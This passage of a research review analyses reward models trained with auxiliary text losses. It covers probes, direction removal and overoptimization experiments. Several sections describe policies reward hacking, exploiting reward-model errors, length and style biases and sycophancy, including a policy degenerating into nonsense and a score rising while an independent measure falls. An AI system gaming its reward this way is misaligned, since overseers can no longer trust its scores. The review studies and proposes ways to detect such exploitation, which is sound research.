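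Studies of language models don't support a simple link between effective rank and quality either. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small models and found that the best ones often had language heads of high effective rank, but there were many exceptions. Among models of one size with nearly the same loss, the head's effective rank ranged from 40 to 80 percent of the maximum. Batch size and weight decay strongly affected effective rank without consistently improving performance. The effective rank of the final hidden states varied less and didn't predict performance either. JRM's models at least shared their training settings, which Kulkarni and colleagues require for any such comparison.

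Li, Agrawal and colleagues tracked an 8-billion-parameter model through post-training. Effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning and DPO and fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the same kind of loss as JRM's text loss, so a higher effective rank may be an ordinary result of learning to predict text. A higher effective rank also didn't guarantee generalization. In a smaller model, later pretraining checkpoints had higher effective ranks and fitted familiar data better after fine-tuning, but did no better on unfamiliar data.

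The same study shows that the directions with the most variance aren't necessarily the most important. Removing the top ten from a 7-billion-parameter model lowered its accuracy on science questions only from 97.0 to 96.6 percent, while keeping only those ten lowered it to 15.5 percent. Researchers also disagree about whether a higher effective rank is better. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) treats it as a sign of noisier features.

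Even if wider hidden states do help, they don't favor either main view of the text loss, because both predict them. On the preservation view, preference training narrows the hidden states and the text loss prevents this. On the content view, critiques add features. Measuring the effective rank of the original Qwen3-VL backbone would help distinguish the two. A value near 92 would suggest that critiques had prevented a collapse, and a value near 47 would suggest that they had added features. But networks with the same effective rank can represent entirely different things, so measuring specific features would be more informative.

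### Probes for specific defects

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's hidden states while the network's weights stay fixed. Huo and colleagues built MRMBench, a benchmark that uses probes to test for six properties of a response: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each property, they trained a linear classifier on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labeled responses and tested it on about 1,000 others. The classifier takes the same hidden state as the reward head. The benchmark has an easy version with two labels per property and a hard version with three.

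Reward models with higher probe accuracy tended to be more useful for training language models. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs and used each to train a language model by reinforcement learning. The language models' win rates had a correlation of 0.89 with probe accuracy, 0.78 with accuracy on RM-Bench and 0.34 with accuracy on RewardBench. Since the ten reward models differed mainly in the amount of training data, more data may have raised both probe accuracy and win rates without one causing the other.

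On MRMBench, a GRM reward model built on Llama 3 8B had an average probe accuracy of 76.1 percent on the easy version and 64.3 percent on the hard one. FsfairX, a reward model built on the same backbone without GRM's text loss, reached 76.4 and 64.0 percent. These results don't show that a text loss makes the six properties easier to detect, but the comparison didn't control for training data. The probes also have problems on the hard coherence task, where four models scored between 17.9 and 21.5 percent, below the 33 percent expected from random guessing, although the same models scored 63 to 73 percent on the easy version.

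A successful probe shows that a property is present in the hidden states. It doesn't show that the score depends on that property, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out for language models in general. According to *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), a successful probe also doesn't show that the network learned the property in pretraining. GRM's runs with a frozen backbone were in effect a probe for preference, with the advantage of starting from the pretrained network.

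For JRM, a researcher could label edited images for defects that critiques mention and captions usually don't, such as distorted faces, and train the same probe on four models. The two views predict different results:

| Model | Preservation view | Content view |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained backbone | High accuracy | Low accuracy |
| Preferences only | Low | Low |
| Preferences and captions | High | Low |
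| Preferences and critiques | High | High |

The probe should use the hidden state that the reward head reads.

Yang, Long and colleagues offer a looser test of what JRM's backbone represents. They had the language head write feedback on poor edits, then gave that feedback to the image-editing model for a second attempt. They rated the results with VIEScore, an automatic measure that relies on a separate multimodal model. Scores rose by an average of 0.44 points for edits that began below 7 and 2.39 points for those that began below 3. They conclude that the language head can read out defects from the shared representation.

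The comparison does not include second attempts made without feedback. Edits chosen for their very low scores would tend to improve on a second attempt anyway, with the worst improving most. Even if the feedback helped, the language head may have drawn on the images directly instead of the hidden state that produces the score.

### Removing a direction and rescoring

To test whether the score depends on a property, researchers can remove it from the hidden states and score the responses again. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with five reward models. They averaged the hidden states of responses with a property and of similar responses without it, and scaled the difference between the averages to a vector $p$ of length 1. They then removed that direction from every hidden state:

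$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p, \qquad r(h') = r(h) - (p \cdot h)(p \cdot w)$$

The second formula holds for a linear head. If $p$ is perpendicular to $w$, the property can be perfectly detectable but have no direct effect on the score.

Removing a direction for length reduced the correlation between length and score in the oldest model from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy across the five models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. The same method reduced a bias against answers that express uncertainty, but it failed for sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored agreeing in 24 to 63 percent of the cases they otherwise judged correctly. Removing one direction couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right.

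Other researchers use sparse autoencoders, networks that break hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suppressed features linked to style in six reward models, which raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs by 7.3 points on average without retraining. The models must already have contained the information needed for better rankings, but style outweighed it. A text loss could therefore improve a score by changing the balance between existing features, as in the toy case. *SAFER* (2025) similarly isolated safety features in a reward model and tested them by using them to corrupt or clean its preference data.

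Nadaf's results show why such interventions are necessary. When Nadaf split the score of a reward model from the Skywork family into a sum of parts, the last three layers appeared to contribute most. But when Nadaf swapped parts of the computation between a preferred and a rejected response, early layers mattered most. For one helpfulness pair, the last layer made the largest contribution to the sum, 5.6 points, while a swap in the first layer had the largest effect, 30.3 points. The two methods' rankings of importance had an average correlation of −0.26 in one reward model and −0.03 in another, though each average covers only three pairs of responses.

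Adding a direction to the hidden state just before a linear head changes the score linearly, whatever the direction represents. Nadaf also added directions for concepts such as agreement and verbosity to the Skywork model's hidden states, and read the straight-line response of the score as a strong sign that the model represents the concepts linearly. The linear head alone could explain that response. The slopes fit this explanation, since for all six concepts the slope is 2.8 to 3.0 times the cosine similarity between the concept's direction and $w$. An intervention at an earlier layer would also test what the later layers do with the concept.

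To apply the method to JRM, a researcher would first find a direction for distorted faces in the caption model and another in the critique model. They would then remove each direction at an earlier layer and rescore pairs that differ in this defect. If critiques taught the model to judge faces, accuracy should fall further in the critique model than in the caption model. Removing a random direction from each model would show how much removing any direction lowers accuracy.

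### Distance from the pretrained network

The preservation view also predicts that, on the same inputs, a model trained with a text loss will have hidden states closer to those of the pretrained backbone than a model trained on preferences alone. Kumar and colleagues measured such distances in image classifiers, but the GRM and JRM papers report none. The measurement would be more informative for JRM, because ten epochs of training on critiques at a high weight could move its backbone further than preference training does. If the backbone moved further and the model still scored better, keeping the network near its starting point couldn't explain the gain.

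A linear regression that predicts the pretrained hidden states from the new ones, tested on unfamiliar inputs, would be a better measure than the plain distance between the two. A good fit would mean that the old features survive in some form, even if their scale has changed. The distance would be misleading because shifting or rotating all the hidden states together makes it large without losing any information.

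A text loss that keeps a reward model close to its pretrained network may preserve the network's biases along with its useful features. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how reward models scored one-word answers to the same question and found that the models appear to inherit idiosyncratic biases from their base models.

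## Whether the gains survive optimization against the score

A benchmark tests a reward model on responses collected in advance, but a policy in training writes new responses and drifts toward those the reward model overrates. Two equally accurate reward models can therefore train very different policies, since even a rare error does great damage if the policy learns to exploit it repeatedly.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used generative reward models to train story-writing policies. A separate judge with 32 billion parameters rated the results in Elo points, the scale used for chess players. Training raised one 4-billion-parameter reward model's agreement with the judge from 60.0 to 83.2 percent of test pairs. The policy that learned from the trained reward model peaked at 803 points but had fallen to 501 by step 460, below the 542 points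 of the policy that learned from the untrained version at the same step.

In the same study, reward models that reasoned in writing before their verdict were more accurate than those that answered directly, but the direct ones produced policies with higher peak performance in seven of eight matched comparisons. This is some evidence against the view that a critique is most useful before scoring, although the two kinds of reward model also differed in how they were trained.

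### GRM under best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning

Yang, Ding and colleagues tested GRM using a gold reward model in place of human judges, following Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Their gold model has 7 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on all of Unified-Feedback. They used it to label 20,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on those pairs. The policy was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

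For best-of-n selection, the policy wrote up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 5. With the 7-billion-parameter proxies, the average gold score rose by 1.5 for GRM and 0.5 for the ordinary reward model. If the gold scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a response 1.5 points better would win 82 percent of comparisons, and one 0.5 points better would win 62 percent. GRM's gold score was still rising at 405 responses, so the test did not reach its peak.

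The reinforcement-learning test used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that updates the policy in small steps. Training made one pass through the 20,000 prompts, with no penalty for moving away from the original policy. Both the gold and proxy scores rose with GRM, while the comparison methods' gold scores soon began to fall even as their proxy scores kept rising. One comparison method used the lowest score from an ensemble of three reward models, and its policy ended up answering a question about flying a kite with repeated nonsense words.

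Label smoothing had beaten the ordinary reward model on RewardBench in one setting, but here its gold score dropped quickly, and it did worse than the other comparison methods.

These tests favor GRM in two ways. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that overoptimization is especially severe when preference data is limited, and 20,000 pairs is a small training set. GRM's advantage could shrink with more data, as it did on some accuracy tests. GRM's default reward head also has two layers, while the comparison models have a linear head, so the text loss may not explain the whole difference.

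### Training with a quarter of the labels flipped

Yang, Ding and colleagues repeated the tests after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected responses in 25 percent of the training pairs. Most of the comparison methods overoptimized more severely than before. GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and did not fall much afterward.

Random flips mainly test overfitting. Even if the gold model always chooses the same one of two responses, the flipped labels favor that response only 75 percent of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. A reward model that separates its training pairs by much more than this has probably memorized some of the wrong labels. The text loss apparently limits such memorization.

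The result is weaker evidence about consistent mistakes. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, trace overoptimization to both noisy labels and shortcuts such as length and style. Random label flips don't push the reward model toward any particular feature, but annotators who favor long answers push it toward length in every batch. Yang, Ding and colleagues themselves caution that synthetic noise may not resemble real annotation errors.

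The flips also affected GRM's text loss, whose target is the response labeled as preferred, so a quarter of the target texts were responses the gold model had rejected. GRM's continued advantage fits the view that its text loss works by preserving the backbone rather than by teaching it what good responses look like.

### What the gold model can and cannot show

A gold model can score every response at every stage of training, so researchers can see when the proxy's scores begin to diverge from the gold model's. This comparison can't reveal errors that both models share. If the gold model scores confident answers too highly, the proxy learns to do the same from its labels. A policy that becomes more confident then raises both scores, and researchers count this as an improvement. Shared errors are especially likely for the 7-billion-parameter proxies, because they and the gold model all started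 from Mistral 7B Instruct models.

The gold model may also be unreliable on the unusual responses that optimization produces. Raychev and colleagues raise this concern about their own judge, which matched readers' votes on 79 percent of held-out pairs of human-written stories. That figure doesn't establish how well the judge evaluates stories written by a policy optimized for hundreds of steps. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive overall.

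The final PPO policies were also compared on 100 prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The policy trained with GRM beat the one trained with the ordinary reward model by 68 to 27 for the smaller proxies and 73 to 21 for the larger ones, with the rest tied. These margins are too large to be chance. However, the ordinary reward model had made its policy worse by then, so the comparison doesn't show that GRM's policy was better than the policy before PPO.

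### A less favorable rerun

Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran similar tests in 2025 with the same gold model and policy. When they trained on 20,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, GRM's gold score rose quickly under PPO and then declined. It rose slowly and leveled off under best-of-n selection with the 2-billion-parameter proxy. GRM still did better than the ordinary reward model, whose best-of-n gold score fell, but it only delayed overoptimization.

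They also trained the proxies on Skywork80K, a different preference dataset, but kept the Unified-Feedback prompts for optimization. The smaller GRM's gold score rose under PPO but fell under best-of-n selection as the number of responses grew. At 7 billion parameters, neither GRM nor the ordinary reward model showed clear overoptimization.

The fall in the smaller model's score is hard to interpret. In the original study, the gold model labeled the proxies' training pairs, so any disagreement between them was the proxy's error. The labels in Skywork80K reflect other judgments of quality, so even a proxy that learned them perfectly could choose responses that the gold model scores lower.

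GRM also lost to the paper's own method, which has a second head that predicts quality ratings. With GPT-4o as the judge on 500 prompts, that method's PPO policy beat GRM's by 69.5 to 30.1 percent in one setting and 65.7 to 33.6 percent in another. This is a reason to think informative targets can help more than regularization alone.

### Length and style

If a reward model overrates long, detailed answers, a policy can easily raise its score by writing them. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a policy trained on the ordinary score was rated higher only on complexity and verbosity, and lower on helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Their own model supplied these ratings, so the ratings are not independent.

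RM-Bench tests the same weakness without training a policy. The better response is the more detailed one in its easy pairs and the more concise one in its hard pairs. Zhang and colleagues collected results for three published GRM models, which scored between 82.2 and 89.9 percent on the easy pairs but between 44.0 and 48.6 percent on the hard ones, where random guessing would score 50. Of the six other reward models they listed, five scored between 50.1 and 56.1 percent on the hard pairs and one scored 46.6.

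The comparison shows that GRM's text loss doesn't remove the bias. Whether the loss made it worse is unclear, because these models differ in size and training data.

*HARVE* (2026) tests this more broadly, with 1,203 pairs that match a good response with one that exploits a known weakness. The pairs cover 13 kinds of exploit, and all eight reward models tested failed severely on some of them. The researchers reduced these failures by editing only the reward head's weights, removing the part aligned with features of such exploits. A text loss never acts on the reward head directly, so a better backbone may not be enough to fix these failures.

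### MATH-Minos and checkable answers

Gao, Cai and colleagues did not need a gold model because they measured whether the policy solved math problems. They used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already specialized in mathematics. The reward came from either the plain verifier or MATH-Minos, the verifier first trained to predict critiques.

| Policy | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
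| Before PPO | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| PPO with the plain verifier | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| PPO with MATH-Minos | 83.6 | 32.8 |

The critiques added 1.8 points on GSM8K and 1.5 on MATH500. The GSM8K gain is about 24 of 1,319 problems. If the two GSM8K scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gain could be chance. The precision of the MATH500 result is unclear, because no single run on 500 problems can score 31.3 percent. The figure may be an average of several runs or come from the full set of 5,000 problems. Each verifier also has only one PPO result, and PPO results vary between runs.

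Checking final answers is a better test than relying on another model's opinion, but it doesn't catch solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step. MATH-Minos may handle these better than the plain verifier. It gave 600 such training solutions an average score of 0.105, compared with the plain verifier's 0.234, so a policy would get less reward for producing them. The PPO results can't show whether this happened, since they measure only whether final answers are correct.

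### JRM and image editing

Yang, Long and colleagues used their reward models to train OmniGen2, an image-editing model, with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. OmniGen2 produced 12 edits for each instruction, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. A KL penalty discouraged large changes to the model. The table shows the improvement on two benchmarks, GEdit-Bench and ImageEdit-Bench, where OmniGen2 scored 6.42 and 3.44 before this training.

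| Text used to train the reward model | GEdit-Bench | ImageEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.82 | +0.23 |
| Captions | +0.89 | +0.32 |
| Mismatched critiques | +0.49 | +0.15 |
| Critiques (JRM) | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| Critiques (JRM), mean of three runs | +0.95 ± 0.06 | +0.48 ± 0.04 |

The order matches the reward models' accuracy, but only JRM has results from more than one reinforcement-learning run. If the other versions vary between runs as much as JRM does, with standard deviation $s$, the difference between JRM's three-run mean and a single run of another version has a standard error of $s\sqrt{1 + 1/3}$, or about 0.07 on GEdit-Bench and 0.05 on ImageEdit-Bench. Because three runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, a difference has to exceed about 4.3 standard errors to be significant at the 5 percent level, which is 0.30 on GEdit-Bench and 0.20 on ImageEdit-Bench.

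| JRM's three-run mean compared with | GEdit-Bench | ImageEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Captions | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Mismatched critiques | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Difference needed | 0.30 | 0.20 |

JRM clearly beats mismatched critiques on both benchmarks, but it clearly beats no text only on ImageEdit-Bench. Its advantage over captions is too small on both benchmarks to rule out chance, as is the advantage of captions over no text (0.07 and 0.09). Even the clear differences are tentative, because the three runs varied only the reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model with the same critiques could change the results by more than those runs differed.

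The experiment also optimizes less strongly against the reward model than GRM's PPO test did. JRM's reward and the GEdit-Bench score rose together during training, with no sign of the later decline that marks overoptimization. Even the reward model trained on mismatched critiques, by far the least accurate of the five training signals, improved the image editor. The results therefore show how useful each score is under moderate optimization, but not how long it would remain useful if optimization continued.

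JRM also improved a stronger image editor, UniRef-Image-Edit, though only by 0.12 and 0.08. There is no matching run without the text loss, so the critiques' contribution to those gains is unknown.

### Which view the results favor

GRM's results fit the preservation view, since its target texts contain no evaluation and it tolerated wrong labels well. But the best evidence for that view came from the version trained on unrelated text, and Yang, Ding and colleagues report only its accuracy. Optimizing a policy against that version would show whether preservation alone keeps the policy from exploiting errors in the score.

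Results from the other two systems somewhat favor the content view. MATH-Minos's PPO gain, if it is real, is as hard to explain by preservation as its accuracy gain. JRM's advantage on ImageEdit-Bench shows that training on critiques can improve a policy, but crediting the critiques' evaluative content requires the comparison with captions, where the evidence is only suggestive. Reinforcement-learning results for the critiques written without a score would show whether the policy benefits when the critiques can't simply restate the label, but those results are also missing.

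### When the critique and the score disagree

A model could describe a flaw correctly in its critique and still give the response a high score, because neither training loss requires the language head and the reward head to agree. The policy is rewarded only for the score, so reinforcement learning would exploit such a disagreement.

Written critiques can contradict themselves. Gao, Cai and colleagues found that a version of MATH-Minos trained only to write critiques sometimes labeled a step wrong and then labeled the whole solution correct, or the reverse. They saw the same inconsistency in GPT-4.

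For JRM, the closest evidence comes from the experiment in which its language head wrote feedback on poor edits and the image editor tried again. Yang, Long and colleagues report that VIEScore, the outside measure, and JRM's own score both rose on average. Their groups overlap, however, since edits that began below 3 are also among those that began below 5 and below 7. Separating the groups gives a different picture:

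| VIEScore before feedback | Edits | Average change in VIEScore | Average change in JRM's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | 91 | +2.4 | +0.4 |
| 3 to 5 | 78 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 5 to 7 | 85 | −1.1 | +0.3 |

For edits that initially scored between 5 and 7, the second attempt scored lower on VIEScore, an independent measure, but higher on JRM. VIEScore also makes mistakes, so JRM may have been right about some of these edits. Still, a score that rises while an independent measure falls is a sign of overoptimization, and here it appeared after a single round of feedback.

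A direct test would use JRM in a much longer training run with a weaker KL penalty. At regular intervals, the language head would write critiques of the highest-scoring edits, and people would check both the edits and the critiques. If the critiques still described flaws that the score had stopped penalizing, the backbone would contain the necessary information but the reward head would not be using it. Developers could then use occasional critiques as a warning that the policy had begun to exploit the score. If the critiques also missed the flaws, they would not provide that warning.
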